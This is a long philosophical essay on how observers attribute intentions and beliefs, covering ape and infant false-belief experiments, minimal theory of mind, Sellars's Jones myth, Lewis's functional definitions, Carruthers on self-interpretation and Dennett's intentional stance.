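The usual reply is that attributing knowledge is simpler than storing a rule for every occasion. Suppose a chimpanzee can find out where food is in four ways, by seeing it, smelling it, hearing it drop or finding it the day before, and may then do any of five things, such as heading for the food, guarding it or waiting for a rival to leave. An observer who links each way of finding out directly to each action needs 4 × 5 = 20 rules. An observer who links the four ways of finding out to knowledge, and knowledge to the five actions, needs only 4 + 5 = 9. The psychologist Andrew Whiten calls a state that connects the two sets in this way an intervening variable.

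Povinelli and Vonk do not think the mentalistic hypothesis is more economical. An observer who attributes knowledge to others still needs behavioural categories to recognise when somebody knows something, so the hypothesis adds an assumption without removing any. They concede that it could explain some imaginable data more economically, but deny that the data on chimpanzees were of that kind.

They are right that the observer needs the categories, but the middle term reduces the number of links between them, and their reply does not affect that. They could say that the middle term is itself a behavioural abstraction, but an animal seeing food does not look much like one hearing it drop. Seeing and hearing both tell an animal where the food is, and a category that grouped them for that reason would be quite close to knowledge. If an observer saw others use a fifth way of finding out, and then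 expected all five kinds of behaviour without further learning, that would be good evidence for such a category. Economy alone would not be good evidence, since an animal may well get by with twenty crude rules.

### Learning from one's own blindfold

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, was also sceptical of the evidence from apes, but suggested a way to get better evidence. In Povinelli and Vonk's version of her test, a chimpanzee puts a red bucket over its head and cannot see, then puts on a blue one and can see through it. Later it meets two people, one wearing each bucket. For the test to work, the colour must have no natural connection with seeing, and the chimpanzee must never have watched anyone else wear the buckets. If it then begs from the person in the blue bucket, it cannot be relying on anything it has seen people do in buckets. It has its own experience to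 go on, which is the kind of knowledge that Gauld and Shotter thought essential.

Meltzoff and Brooks (2008), in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, tested whether infants' own experience with blindfolds affects how they respond to a blindfolded adult. At 12 months, infants usually look where an adult turns, even if the adult is wearing a blindfold. Infants of this age who had found out that a blindfold blocked their own view followed the blindfolded adult's turn less than infants who had only seen and felt the blindfold or had tried one with a window in it. In a second experiment, some 18-month-olds played with a trick blindfold that they could see through. According to the University of Washington, only these infants followed the adult's gaze when she put on a blindfold. Bower reports that 18-month-olds rarely think a blindfolded person can see.

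In 2011 Atsushi Senju and colleagues combined the blindfolds with a false-belief test. For five minutes, 36 infants aged 18 months handled either opaque blindfolds or trick ones that looked the same. They then watched a film in which a puppet put a toy in the left-hand of two boxes while a woman watched. She put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. When she took the blindfold off, 14 of the 18 infants who had worn opaque blindfolds looked first at the window through which she would reach for the left-hand box, compared with 6 of the 18 who had worn trick ones. Both groups saw the same film, so no cue in it can explain the difference between them.

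Heyes later objected that the infants who had worn trick blindfolds might have found the woman's blindfold less distracting, and so paid more attention when the toy disappeared. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action* (2019), checked for this in a similar experiment with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. The apes first looked at objects through a cloth barrier, which was opaque for 23 of them and see-through for 24. The two barriers looked identical from a distance. The apes then watched a film in which a man saw an object go into one of two boxes and then hid behind the barrier. An ape-like character moved the object to the other box and then removed it. When the man came back, he reached towards the space between the boxes for six seconds.

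Only 30 of the apes looked at either box during those six seconds. The 13 who knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object, while the 17 who knew it as see-through had no clear preference (p = 0.033 for the difference). The groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. They also did not differ in how closely they had watched the object move, so Heyes's objection does not explain the result. The effect is still fairly small, and it was found on one of two measures in fewer than two-thirds of the animals.

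Other results with animals are mixed. In earlier tests, chimpanzees did not use their own experience of masks and visors to decide whom to beg from or whose gaze to follow, but they did use their experience of screens when trying to steal food from a competitor. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that most dogs learned which screen they could see through and chose it when they wanted to watch the experimenter. But the dogs followed her gaze in the same way whether or not her view was blocked.

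The infant result also depends on a measure whose results have been hard to replicate. A team that included Perner tested 48 two- to three-year-olds and did not find that they looked ahead to where a person with a false belief would search. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) did not find this in 66 two-year-olds either, though the children's looking times and pupils did respond to some actions that did not fit the person's belief. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) could not reproduce evidence from looking times that 18-month-olds expect people to act on false beliefs, but fully replicated a finding that two-year-olds are sensitive to other people's ignorance. Kano and colleagues report that replications with humans have been least successful for the version of the story they used with apes. None of this counts directly against Meltzoff and Brooks, who measured gaze-following and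 did not test for false beliefs.

An infant could also pass these tests by using a rule about lines of sight. She may already expect people to look for a thing where they last had a clear line of sight to it. Wearing the blindfold teaches her whether the cloth blocks lines of sight, and she can then apply the rule to other people who wear it. Meltzoff and Brooks answer that the infants have at least learned how the blindfold affects them and have applied this to somebody else. That seems right, and a rule learned only by watching others would not have been enough, but an infant could do this without a concept of seeing. Andrews argues that Povinelli and Vonk's bucket test fails by their own standard, and recommends testing whether chimpanzees look for explanations of odd behaviour instead of asking them to predict it.

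### What would a test for intention look like?

These experiments test whether animals understand what others see and believe, not what they intend. When David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, they listed intention first among mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* explains that Dennett and two other philosophers steered research towards false beliefs. An animal that expects a rival to go for a ripe fig may be responding only to its own wish for the fig, whereas a rival with a false belief about where the fig is disagrees with the observer.

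The best-known experiments on intention contrast a person who will not do something with a person who cannot. Brozzo's *Ascribing Proto-Intentions* describes a 2005 study by Tanya Behne and colleagues in which an adult failed to pass a toy to infants aged between 6 and 18 months. Sometimes the adult was unwilling to hand it over, and sometimes she tried but failed, for example by letting it slip. Six-month-olds reacted the same way to both. From nine months, infants were more impatient with the unwilling adult, although they went without the toy in both cases. Call and colleagues had used a similar procedure with chimpanzees in 2004.

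The infants were evidently reacting to more than the result. But withholding a toy looks different from dropping one, and infants have many chances to learn that a toy usually arrives soon after somebody fumbles with it. Similarly, Povinelli and Vonk say that an animal could use behaviour alone to distinguish spilling juice by accident from pouring it out on purpose.

One could rule out such learning by combining this experiment with Heyes's idea. Suppose an infant tries on a red glove that is too stiff for her to close her fingers, and a blue one that bends easily. An adult then puts on one glove and touches a toy on the table without picking it up, making the same movements with either glove. If the infant is more patient when the glove is red, she must be using what she learned from her own hand. But she might still be using a rule about what stiff gloves do to hands, just as she might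 use one about lines of sight.

A more basic problem is that the infant has already tried to do many things, so the glove would give her a new experience of failing but not of intending. A test of this kind could therefore show that observers use what they know from acting, but not that they need it.

In 2001, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton published an experiment comparing scrub-jays that had pursued a particular goal, stealing food other birds had hidden, with jays that had not. All the jays hid some food in private and some while another bird watched. Later, when they were alone, the thieves moved the food that the watching bird had seen them hide and left the rest. The other jays moved little. Perhaps the thieves suspected the watching bird would steal because they had stolen food themselves. But stealing also teaches a jay that hidden food can disappear, which it could learn without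 thinking about what the other bird intends.

In 2011, Robert Lurz and Carla Krachun proposed a different test of whether chimpanzees attribute "internal goals", which are perceptions that lead fairly directly to action, as when an animal sees food and moves towards it. A chimpanzee first learns that a human competitor always takes the larger of two grapes. It then watches an experimenter put the larger grape in a container that makes it look smaller, and the smaller grape in one that makes it look larger. The competitor, who did not see this, comes in and looks at the containers. If the chimpanzee understands how the grapes look to him, it should expect him to choose the smaller grape, and should choose the larger one itself. Roche objects that the chimpanzee could make this prediction using the rule that competitors take whichever grape looks larger *to me*. To use that rule, it needs to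 know how the grapes look to itself, but it doesn't need to attribute anything to the competitor. An observer could therefore know her own states from the inside and still use them only as another cue for predicting behaviour.

### Between a rule and an intention

Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, describe an observer who does more than follow behaviour rules but has no concept of belief. They compare her to Sinéad, who knows nothing about toxins but usually avoids being poisoned because she avoids food that smells foul. They ask whether an observer could likewise keep track of something simpler in place of belief.

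Their observer uses four principles. The first is that movements have goals. A movement's goal is, roughly, an outcome that such movements have produced before and that helps explain why this one is happening. The second is that an agent can act on an object only after "encountering" it, which requires the object to have been close enough, well enough lit and not hidden from her. The third is that an agent "registers" an object where she last encountered it, and will succeed in acting on it only if it is still there. The fourth is that she will act as if the object were there even if it isn't.

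These principles are enough to predict Maxi's behaviour in the story. He last encountered his chocolate in the box, so he registers it there, and the observer expects him to go to the box although the chocolate is now in the cupboard. Registering is the kind of intervening variable that the argument from economy requires, because the same principle applies to anything an agent might do with any object.

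The minimal theory cannot explain behaviour that depends on how someone thinks of a person or thing. Mitch may believe that Charly is in Baltimore but, not knowing that Charly is Samantha, keep looking for Samantha elsewhere. Registering relates Mitch to a person and a place, not to a way of thinking about that person, so if he registers Charly in Baltimore, he also registers Samantha there. An observer with only the minimal theory could not understand why he keeps looking. Butterfill and Apperly suggest testing infants with a puppet that looks like a different person from each of two sides, and Kano and colleagues think apes need a similar test. Intentions raise the same difficulty, since Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta but did not intend to marry his mother, even though Jocasta was his mother.

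The minimal theory gives the observer a substitute for belief but none for intention, since its goals are only outcomes. Brozzo proposes one, the proto-intention. On Bratman's view, a person's intentions should be consistent with all her other intentions and beliefs. Someone who means to write tomorrow and is invited on a country walk may have to consider her deadline, her doctor's advice about exercise and much else. Brozzo doubts that infants of 9 to 18 months could attribute a state with so many connections, and thinks that adults often don't need to. A proto-intention has to fit only the agent's other proto-intentions about the same means and ends, and her information about how to reach the end in her present circumstances. An observer who attributed only proto-intentions would expect the woman at the locked door to try the back door, but could not work out that a man who intends to retire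 to the coast in ten years will turn down a job today.

Unlike registrations, proto-intentions are meant to be states that some creatures really have. Brozzo draws on Susan Hurley's suggestion that animals may reason well only in some contexts. A chimpanzee might infer that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C, yet fail to make the same kind of inference about which tree has the most fruit. An observer could learn about proto-intentions from having them, but Brozzo leaves open whether she would attribute them by simulation or by using a theory.

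Schwier and colleagues have some evidence that infants notice the choice of means. They showed 32 twelve-month-olds a toy dog entering a house by the chimney, with the door either locked or open. When the infants had a turn, with the door open, 13 of the 16 who had seen the dog ignore an open door put it down the chimney at least once, compared with 7 of the 16 who had seen the locked door. They conclude that one-year-olds understand others' intentions as choices between plans. However, the difference appeared mainly on the second trial, and infants who had seen the door locked may have been keener to try it once it opened. Even if the infants did notice the choice of means, they needed to understand only that the chimney was a way in and that the door was sometimes another. Gergely and Csibra think infants can compare means in this way without attributing any mental state, and Brozzo does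 not describe an experiment that would show whether they attribute proto-intentions as well.

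## Inferring intentions from a theory of the mind

An observer who expects Maxi to go to the box because he registers his chocolate there explains his behaviour by something nobody can see. Theory-theorists think that people ordinarily understand one another this way, though with a much richer theory. A theory posits unobserved states and describes how they combine to cause behaviour, whereas a list of behaviour rules records only which behaviour follows which circumstances.

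The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), compared this kind of inference with the theory of gases. Measurements show how a gas's volume, pressure and temperature vary together. The kinetic theory explains this pattern in terms of unseen molecules that make up the gas, and a counterpart of the measured law can be derived from a few assumptions about them. Sellars thought ordinary people had always done something similar, if crudely, to explain why things that look alike behave differently.

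People in the same situation often behave differently. Two men at a stop see the same bus pull up, and only one gets on. An observer can explain this by supposing that both believe the bus goes to the station, but one wants to go there and the other wants to go to the hospital. The belief has no typical behaviour of its own, because what each man does also depends on what he wants. An observer who linked the belief directly to boarding would wrongly expect both men to board.

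### Jones and the detective

Sellars imagines prehistoric people who can talk only about public objects and behaviour. They can say what someone's words mean and whether those words are true, but they cannot talk about thoughts. One of them, Jones, notices that people act just as intelligently when they are silent as when they think aloud. A hungry man might say "Here is something to eat" before eating, or he might just eat. Jones suggests that in both cases something like speech goes on inside the man and causes him to eat. He adds that this inner speech involves no hidden tongue and makes no sound.

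Jones teaches the others to explain one another's behaviour with his theory. Tom can now watch Dick and say that Dick is thinking it will rain, and Dick can say the same about himself on the same evidence. Jones then trains Dick by applauding when his reports about himself fit his behaviour and frowning when they don't. Eventually Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without observing his own behaviour. He gains this special access to his own mind last, and he describes his thoughts with a concept he first learned to apply to people in general.

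This reverses the order in Gauld and Shotter's argument. It also avoids Wittgenstein's difficulty about the beetle, since Dick never has to learn the meaning of "thought" from something only he can observe. But Jones and his friends were presumably making plans long before they had a word for them. So the story illustrates how people might acquire a mental concept from a theory, but it doesn't show that a being with no intentions could have come up with one.

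David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains how a theory can give new words meaning. In his example, a detective tells a group of listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's business partner, Y set a time bomb, X gave Z a lead pipe, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they understand them from the story. "X" names whoever did what the story says X did. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum.

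Lewis proposed to treat common-sense psychology like the detective's story. We collect the platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour cause one another, and replace the mental words with variables. The mental states are whichever states fit the result. A very small version can be put together from Bratman's account of intention and some principles listed by Peter Carruthers, in *Simulation and Self-knowledge*. It has four platitudes about three unnamed states, *x*, *y* and *z*:

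1. Someone who is in *x* towards an outcome, and in *y* towards the proposition that a certain action of hers would bring it about, tends to enter *z* towards that action.
2. Someone who is in *z* towards doing a thing when a certain condition holds tends to do it once she is in *y* towards the proposition that the condition holds.
3. Someone who is in *z* towards an action tends to look for means to it, and tends not to enter *z* towards anything that her *y* states rule out combining with it.
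4. Someone who is in *z* towards an action tends to remain so until she is in *y* towards the proposition that she has done it or that she can't.

If T[*x*, *y*, *z*] stands for all four together, the definition is:

⟨desire, belief, intention⟩ = the only ⟨*x*, *y*, *z*⟩ such that T[*x*, *y*, *z*]

To intend to do something is to be in the third of these states towards doing it. This definition is not circular, because the words being defined do not occur in the platitudes. Other sets of states might well fit these four platitudes, so the definition would need many more to work, including some that connect belief with perception. Lewis also allowed for a few of the platitudes to be false, just as the detective may get the time of the bomb wrong and still be talking about Peacock.

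Some of the words left in the definition may still depend on the concept of intention. Carruthers remarks that even our descriptions of actions presuppose folk psychology, and "look for means" certainly seems to. Lewis wanted the definition to start from stimuli and motor responses, so a strict version would have to describe the looking as movements of the eyes and hands. Nobody has written out such a version, and it would be extremely long.

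If such a definition is possible, a being that had never intended anything could understand it. It would need to understand causes and behaviour, and how a state can be directed at an outcome or a proposition. It would not need to be in *z* itself, just as the detective's listeners need not have conspired to murder anyone. The sixth premise of Gauld and Shotter's argument, that only a being that can intend can know what kind of state an intention is, would then be false.

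Lewis agreed that Sellars's story is a myth, but thought it might be a "good myth", in the sense that our mental words mean just what they would if the story were true. He called this a working hypothesis that he had not tested. His one piece of evidence was that the platitudes sound almost true by definition. A defender of the sixth premise can accept the platitudes and say that they leave out something we know by acting.

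An example from Carruthers makes it harder to say what theories of the mind leave out. Somebody thinks, "If the party is a bore, I shall fall asleep." This could be an intention or a prediction. The same words go through his head either way, and Carruthers says he can find no difference in how the two feel, although he knows immediately which it is. But they can lead to different actions. A man who intends to fall asleep may choose a comfortable armchair, while a man who merely predicts it may ask for coffee.

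Lewis's method also offers an answer to Hempel, who asked where the general law is when we explain the cotton speculator's sale by his fears and beliefs. If "belief" and "fear" are names for whatever states play certain causal roles, then nobody can fear or believe anything unless some states play those roles in a lawful way. Saying that the speculator was afraid therefore implies the laws, though those laws may still be too loose to give the kind of prediction Hempel wanted.

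### From an act to an intention

Suppose Steve's flatmate watches him look into the empty fruit bowl, put on his coat and go out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two sample laws that she might know tacitly. According to the "law of sight", someone with working eyes who looks at an object in good conditions will, other things being equal, see it. So Steve saw the empty bowl, and since people generally believe what they see, he believes there is no fruit in it. According to the "law of the practical syllogism", people decide, other things being equal, to do what they believe will get them what they want.

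The flatmate has to apply the second law backwards and look for a desire and a belief that would have made Steve decide to go out. He might want bananas and believe the corner shop has some. He might want to post a letter or get away from her, but neither would explain why he looked in the bowl. She concludes that he intends to buy bananas. If this is an intention and not just a wish, she can expect him to try the supermarket when he finds the corner shop has sold out.

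Like the observer who simulated Frank outside the café, the flatmate still needs a way to think of possible desires and beliefs and rank them. A theory-theorist can meet this need with further generalisations, such as that people who look into fruit bowls usually want fruit, but must then explain where each one comes from.

### Where the theory comes from

Theory-theorists disagree about how children acquire their theory of mind. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think that a child builds it much as a scientist does, by gathering evidence, forming hypotheses and revising them when they fail. Gopnik (1996) argued that we can learn about both cognitive development and scientific change by comparing them. Others, including Carruthers and the psychologist Alan Leslie, think that much of what the child needs is innate. Carruthers thinks that the core of the theory matures in stages, much as parts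 of the body do, perhaps after certain experiences trigger it.

Carruthers argues that if children were little scientists, it would be astonishing for them all to arrive at the same theory at about the age of four. He also doesn't think they could learn it from adults, who hardly ever teach it explicitly. His most ambitious objection is that a scientist must be able to recognise that her old theory is false, which a three-year-old who doesn't yet have the concept of a false belief could not do. She could therefore never discover that she needed the concept.

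This last objection seems too strong. A child can stop relying on a hypothesis that has led to several wrong predictions without ever thinking "my theory was false". Many supporters of the child-scientist view now describe her learning as Bayesian, meaning that she raises or lowers the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. She needs no concept of belief to do that. The argument from agreement is better, but children everywhere also learn that cups fall when dropped, probably because they all have much the same evidence.

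The success of Bayesian models would not settle the dispute in the other direction either. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* points out that such models need not assume a general-purpose learning mechanism. A Bayesian learner could have several specialised mechanisms, one of which could start out with hypotheses about minds.

Leslie (2000) objects to the child-scientist view for another reason. People form opinions about what makes beliefs false, as they do about whether ghosts exist, and he argues that they must have the concept of belief before they can have opinions about it. This is a problem for Lewis as well as Gopnik, because if a child has the concept first, its place in her theory is not what makes it the concept it is. Carruthers avoids the problem by claiming that the theory itself is innate.

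If either the concepts or the theory is innate, human children do not have to learn what intending is by intending things, and Gauld and Shotter are wrong about the origin of that understanding. The child-scientist view counts against them less clearly, because a child collecting evidence about minds could hardly avoid using what she notices when she reaches for a biscuit herself, though her eventual theory might not depend on it.

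The order in which children come to understand different mental states has seemed to support the view that they develop theories as scientists do. In the sequence Carruthers takes from Wellman, children first explain people by what they want and perceive. They then add belief, but treat it as a kind of copy of the facts, so they cannot properly account for mistaken beliefs. At about four, they begin to allow for false beliefs. Children at the middle stage make consistent errors, as someone with an inadequate theory would.

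Carruthers accepts the same sequence but attributes it to maturation. *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task* (Westra, 2016) describes how the change at age four has divided empiricists and nativists. Simulation theorists can also explain the sequence, since it is probably easier to imagine wanting something one doesn't want than to set aside something one knows.

The sequence also has no clear place for intention. In the small definition above, intention depends on belief, so a child without the concept of belief could not have the adult concept of intention. Yet Levy thinks children begin to understand intentions soon after their first birthday. Perhaps at that age they understand only something simpler, such as Brozzo's proto-intentions. Or perhaps having the concept of intention requires much less of the theory than Lewis's method suggests.

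### What somebody will find relevant

Steve's flatmate expects him to go to the shop "other things being equal", and most of the difficulty in predicting people is in working out whether other things are equal. Steve might stay at home because a parcel is due at noon, because he owes the shopkeeper money, or because it is Wednesday and the shop closes early. The early closing matters only if he knows about it, and the debt matters only if he thinks the shopkeeper will be there. Almost any of his beliefs could be relevant if he also held the right other beliefs.

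The theory could include a law about early closing, but that law would have exceptions, and those exceptions would have their own exceptions. It could instead include the law that people take account of whatever they find relevant, which is true but useless to somebody who doesn't yet know what Steve will find relevant. Heal used this difficulty as a reason to prefer co-cognition, and it is probably the most serious objection to a pure theory-theory.

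A theory-theorist can fairly reply that people's predictions are often vague and often wrong. Nobody needs a complete theory to expect that Steve will probably go to the shop. But if his flatmate knew about the parcel, she would expect him to wait for it, even though she has surely never learned a law relating parcels to bananas.

Carruthers concedes that we use our own grasp of concepts to predict what others will think, which goes a long way towards meeting the objection. If someone believes a brick is cubic, we can predict that he will be surprised if it looks oblong from the other side, because we know what being cubic implies. To predict this from theory alone, we would need a separate clause about the concept of a cube, and others about cows, horses and cars. Carruthers finds it implausible that anyone has learned such a theory, and even more implausible that it is innate, since many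 of the concepts are not. It is much easier to use our own understanding of "cubic" and see what we would be disposed to think.

This argument is about what follows from a single concept, whereas the objection is about which of a person's many beliefs will affect his decision. The same remedy seems to work for both. The flatmate can suppose that she wants a banana and is expecting a parcel, and then consider what to do. She still relies on general principles to know that Steve has beliefs and desires and that these lead to intentions, but she works out the details through her own reasoning.

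Many philosophers now combine the two theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers and George Botterill, and Nichols and Stich, give theory the central role and simulation a supplementary one. Goldman, Heal, and Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft do the opposite. *A Bayesian Framework for False Belief Reasoning in Children* combines the theories in a mathematical model, a network that represents how likely particular causes are to produce particular effects. Such a model shows that the combination is coherent, but not that children reason with it.

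On Carruthers's mixed account, the observer must be able to reason about bricks, shops and parcels, but her concept of intention doesn't come from this reasoning. Gauld and Shotter might object that she still has to think about what to do, and that only an agent can do this. Their objection depends on whether weighing a banana against a parcel on Steve's behalf, without committing to either, already requires the ability to make plans of one's own.

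### Interpreting oneself

If we understand other people's intentions through a theory, we might know our own in the same way, but this doesn't necessarily follow. Dick learned to report his thoughts without observing his behaviour, and Carruthers at first held a similar view about intentions. A physicist who knows enough theory can simply see that a substance is emitting electrons, and a doctor can see a tumour in the blur of an X-ray. Similarly, he thought, we recognise an intention we have just formed as a state with a certain role, without conscious inference. A long-standing intention, such as to retire to the coast, has to come to mind as a present thought before we can recognise it this way.

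He also pointed out that the accounts of mindreading make different predictions about children. If children use one theory to attribute mental states to themselves and others, they should master both at the same time. If they project their own states onto other people, as Goldman and Harris suppose, they should be able to report their own states first. On Gordon's view, they should understand other people first, since fully understanding one's own states takes a more complicated simulation. In *How we know our minds* (1993), Gopnik sided with the first prediction because three-year-olds make matching errors about their own and other people's mental states. However, these children were reporting past states, which they might still have known about directly at the time.

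Carruthers later took a more radical view in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), which Peters (2014) summarises and criticises in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*. Carruthers now allows that we have direct access to sensations, feelings, mental images and inner speech, but not to our judgements, decisions or intentions. We learn about these by quickly and unconsciously interpreting ourselves with the same faculty we use to interpret others. We just have more evidence in our own case. Even when a smoker says to herself "I'll stop smoking", she is not observing her decision, because the words would change nothing unless she had also decided to act on them.

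Carruthers's best-known evidence is a patient called Joe, whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. In an experiment by Michael Gazzaniga, Joe's right hemisphere received the instruction "walk!", and he got up and left the testing van. When asked why, he replied promptly and sincerely that he was going to the house to get a Coke. He had unknowingly made up an intention to explain his behaviour. Carruthers argues that, for all we can tell, we are always in Joe's position. The impression that we know our intentions directly is therefore no evidence that we do. Without other evidence, we should prefer the simpler view that one faculty interprets both ourselves and others.

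Joe's case shows that the impression of direct knowledge can be wrong, but not that it usually is, just as a convincing hallucination doesn't show that we never see anything. Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, point out that "confabulation" could mean any self-attribution that results from interpretation, only the false ones, or only some of the false ones. In the first sense, calling ordinary self-reports confabulations assumes Carruthers's conclusion. If the term covers only false self-attributions, he still has to show that we also arrive at the true ones by interpretation.

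Fiala and Nichols also deny that confabulating feels just like introspecting. People typically have little confidence in what they confabulate about themselves, and much more in their ordinary reports of what they are thinking. This is a good reply to many of the cases, but perhaps not to Joe's, since he does not seem to have hesitated. Evans (2009), in *Introspection, confabulation, and dual-process theory*, sides with Carruthers and holds that all our explanations of ourselves are confabulated. Even if he is right, I may still know perfectly well that I intend to get a Coke while being bad at explaining why I want one.

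Peters raises a harder case from neurology. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome have one hand that acts against their wishes. At dinner with her family, one woman watched her left hand put leftover fish bones in her mouth and later grab her brother's ice cream. She was mortified. Such patients don't invent intentions to explain what the hand does. Patients with utilisation behaviour also respond automatically to objects, for example by brushing their teeth in a doctor's office when somebody puts a toothbrush in front of them, but they see nothing odd in this. One patient had both conditions, and he was troubled by his anarchic left hand but not by the utilisation behaviour of his right.

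Peters argues that if people learn their intentions only by interpreting themselves, this patient's mindreading faculty must have been both working, since he recognised that his left hand's movements were unintended, and faulty, since he failed to recognise this about his right hand's movements. But a working faculty could have received different information about the two hands. Peters had rejected that explanation because some patients with utilisation behaviour seem to have trouble with mindreading in general, but the patient with both conditions is a reason to reconsider it. His case is therefore a puzzle for Carruthers's view but does not refute it.

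Peters also corrects some of Carruthers's evidence. In a 1992 experiment, magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex influenced which index finger people raised. Carruthers writes that they said they were aware of deciding to raise it, but the original paper reports only that 80% of them noticed no effect of the magnet on their responses. In another experiment, weak electrical stimulation of a nearby area gave patients an urge to move a particular part of the body, and stronger stimulation made that part move. Peters suggests that we may sometimes experience intentions directly after all. However, feeling an urge to move a finger is not the same as being committed to moving it.

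In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich (2004) defend a separate mechanism for knowing one's own mind. They trace the modern attack on special self-knowledge to Sellars and then to developmental psychology. On their account, brain damage or illness could impair self-awareness while sparing mindreading, or the reverse, and they suggest that this may happen in some cases of schizophrenia and autism. Carruthers denies that anyone has found a clear example of either pattern.

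If Carruthers's later view is right, it undermines the second premise of Gauld and Shotter's argument, that people know what having an intention is by acting and not by observing themselves or forming a theory. On this view, I can pick out an intention of my own only if I already have the concept and the theory that goes with it, so I can't get the concept from my own case. His earlier view undermines the premise nearly as much, because although I would know my intentions without inference, I would still recognise them as states whose role I understood from the theory.

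Gauld and Shotter could use Anscombe's shopper to resist Carruthers's view. Carruthers thinks of self-knowledge as detecting a state that is already there, and Joe was wrong to think he had detected one. But a man who decides to buy butter usually knows what he is going to do because he has just decided it, without having to detect anything. Joe's remark about the Coke could even have become true in this way, if he had gone on to the house and looked in the fridge. Carruthers can answer that the man must still represent himself as having decided, and that he needs the concept of intention to do so.

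## Assuming that the other is rational

Steve's flatmate used a theory of his inner states to work out that he would buy bananas. She might have reached the same conclusion by asking only what would be sensible for him to do, given what he had seen and what people generally need. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that we predict one another this way all the time and can do it without knowing how minds work. He called this strategy the intentional stance.

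### One chess program, three stances

Dennett often explained the intentional stance by comparing three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. Suppose an opponent has just attacked the computer's queen with a bishop and wants to know how the computer will reply.

If she takes the physical stance, she finds out the state of every circuit and uses the laws of physics to trace the effects of her move through the machine. This would work in principle, but there are far too many circuits for anyone to do it. If she takes the design stance, she ignores the circuits and relies on how the program is written. If she knows that it looks three moves ahead and adds up the value of the pieces left on the board, she can do the same sums and get the same move, provided the machine isn't broken. If she takes the intentional stance, she assumes that the program knows where the pieces are and wants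 to win, and she expects it to save its queen because a good player would.

The intentional stance takes the least work but requires the most assumptions, because the program must be both well designed and in working order. If spilled coffee has damaged the computer, the person predicting its behaviour will have to go back to physics.

The stance has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
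2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same basis.
4. Work out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predict that.

Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. For people, the observer first attributes desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then desires for whatever a person believes will help her get these. False beliefs need a special explanation. Maxi, for example, believes his chocolate is still in the box because he saw it put there and was outside when it was moved. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers her expectations as needed.

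None of Dennett's steps for predicting behaviour mentions intentions, which appear only as what the agent decides to do. To predict that a man who intends to retire to the coast will turn down a job in the city, an observer also needs Bratman's claim that a rational agent doesn't keep reopening questions he has settled. Dennett could accept this as part of rationality.

The method rarely gives a single answer. A typical chess position may have only half a dozen legal moves worth considering, and the observer often can't tell which of these her opponent will choose, but she can rule out most of the others.

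### Real patterns

Dennett then made the much more controversial claim that being reliably predictable from the intentional stance is all there is to having beliefs and desires. This seems to attribute beliefs and desires to too many things. A lectern, for example, behaves just as a rational agent would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replied that we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. We learn nothing new about a lectern by taking the intentional stance, but taking it is often the only practical way to predict what a person will do.

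Perhaps this shows only that we are not very clever. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could predict everything we do from physics alone, and who would no more need the intentional stance for us than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. Dennett thought that such Martians would still miss a real regularity if they didn't see what different ways of doing the same thing have in common. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's finger will move as he dials to order 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have ordered the shares in countless other ways, with different movements and words and much the same effect on the market.

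He also imagined a contest in which a human and a Martian predict what will happen next. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone and says, "Oh, hello dear. You're coming home early?" She asks whether the boss is coming to dinner and tells the caller to pick up some wine. A human listener predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. To predict the same thing, the Martian has to calculate the path of every vehicle on the way. The Martian would be astonished that the human got it right with so little information.

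Critics have still charged that beliefs and desires, on this view, are only useful fictions. Dennett gave them some grounds by calling these states "idealized fictions", and Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no such things. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) instead defended what he called "mild realism", comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is a mathematical point, not a physical part, but it helps us predict when the chair will tip over. The centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock Dennett ever lost is just as well defined, but useless.

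Dennett made the idea of a real pattern more precise by considering how much information it takes to describe something. Imagine a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. If each row consists of ten black dots, ten white dots and so on, a much shorter description is enough. Suppose nine of the dots are the wrong colour. It takes ten bits to pick out one dot from 900, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so listing the exceptions adds about 90 bits, and the description is still far shorter than 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has thought of it. If the dots are random, no shorter description exists.

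"The stockbroker wants 500 shares of General Motors" is a much shorter description than a list of his movements, and it remains useful even if he sometimes forgets things or dials a wrong number. Dennett accepted that two different interpretations of a person might fit her behaviour equally well. If a smoker keeps announcing that she'll stop but keeps buying cigarettes, there may be no fact about whether she intends to stop.

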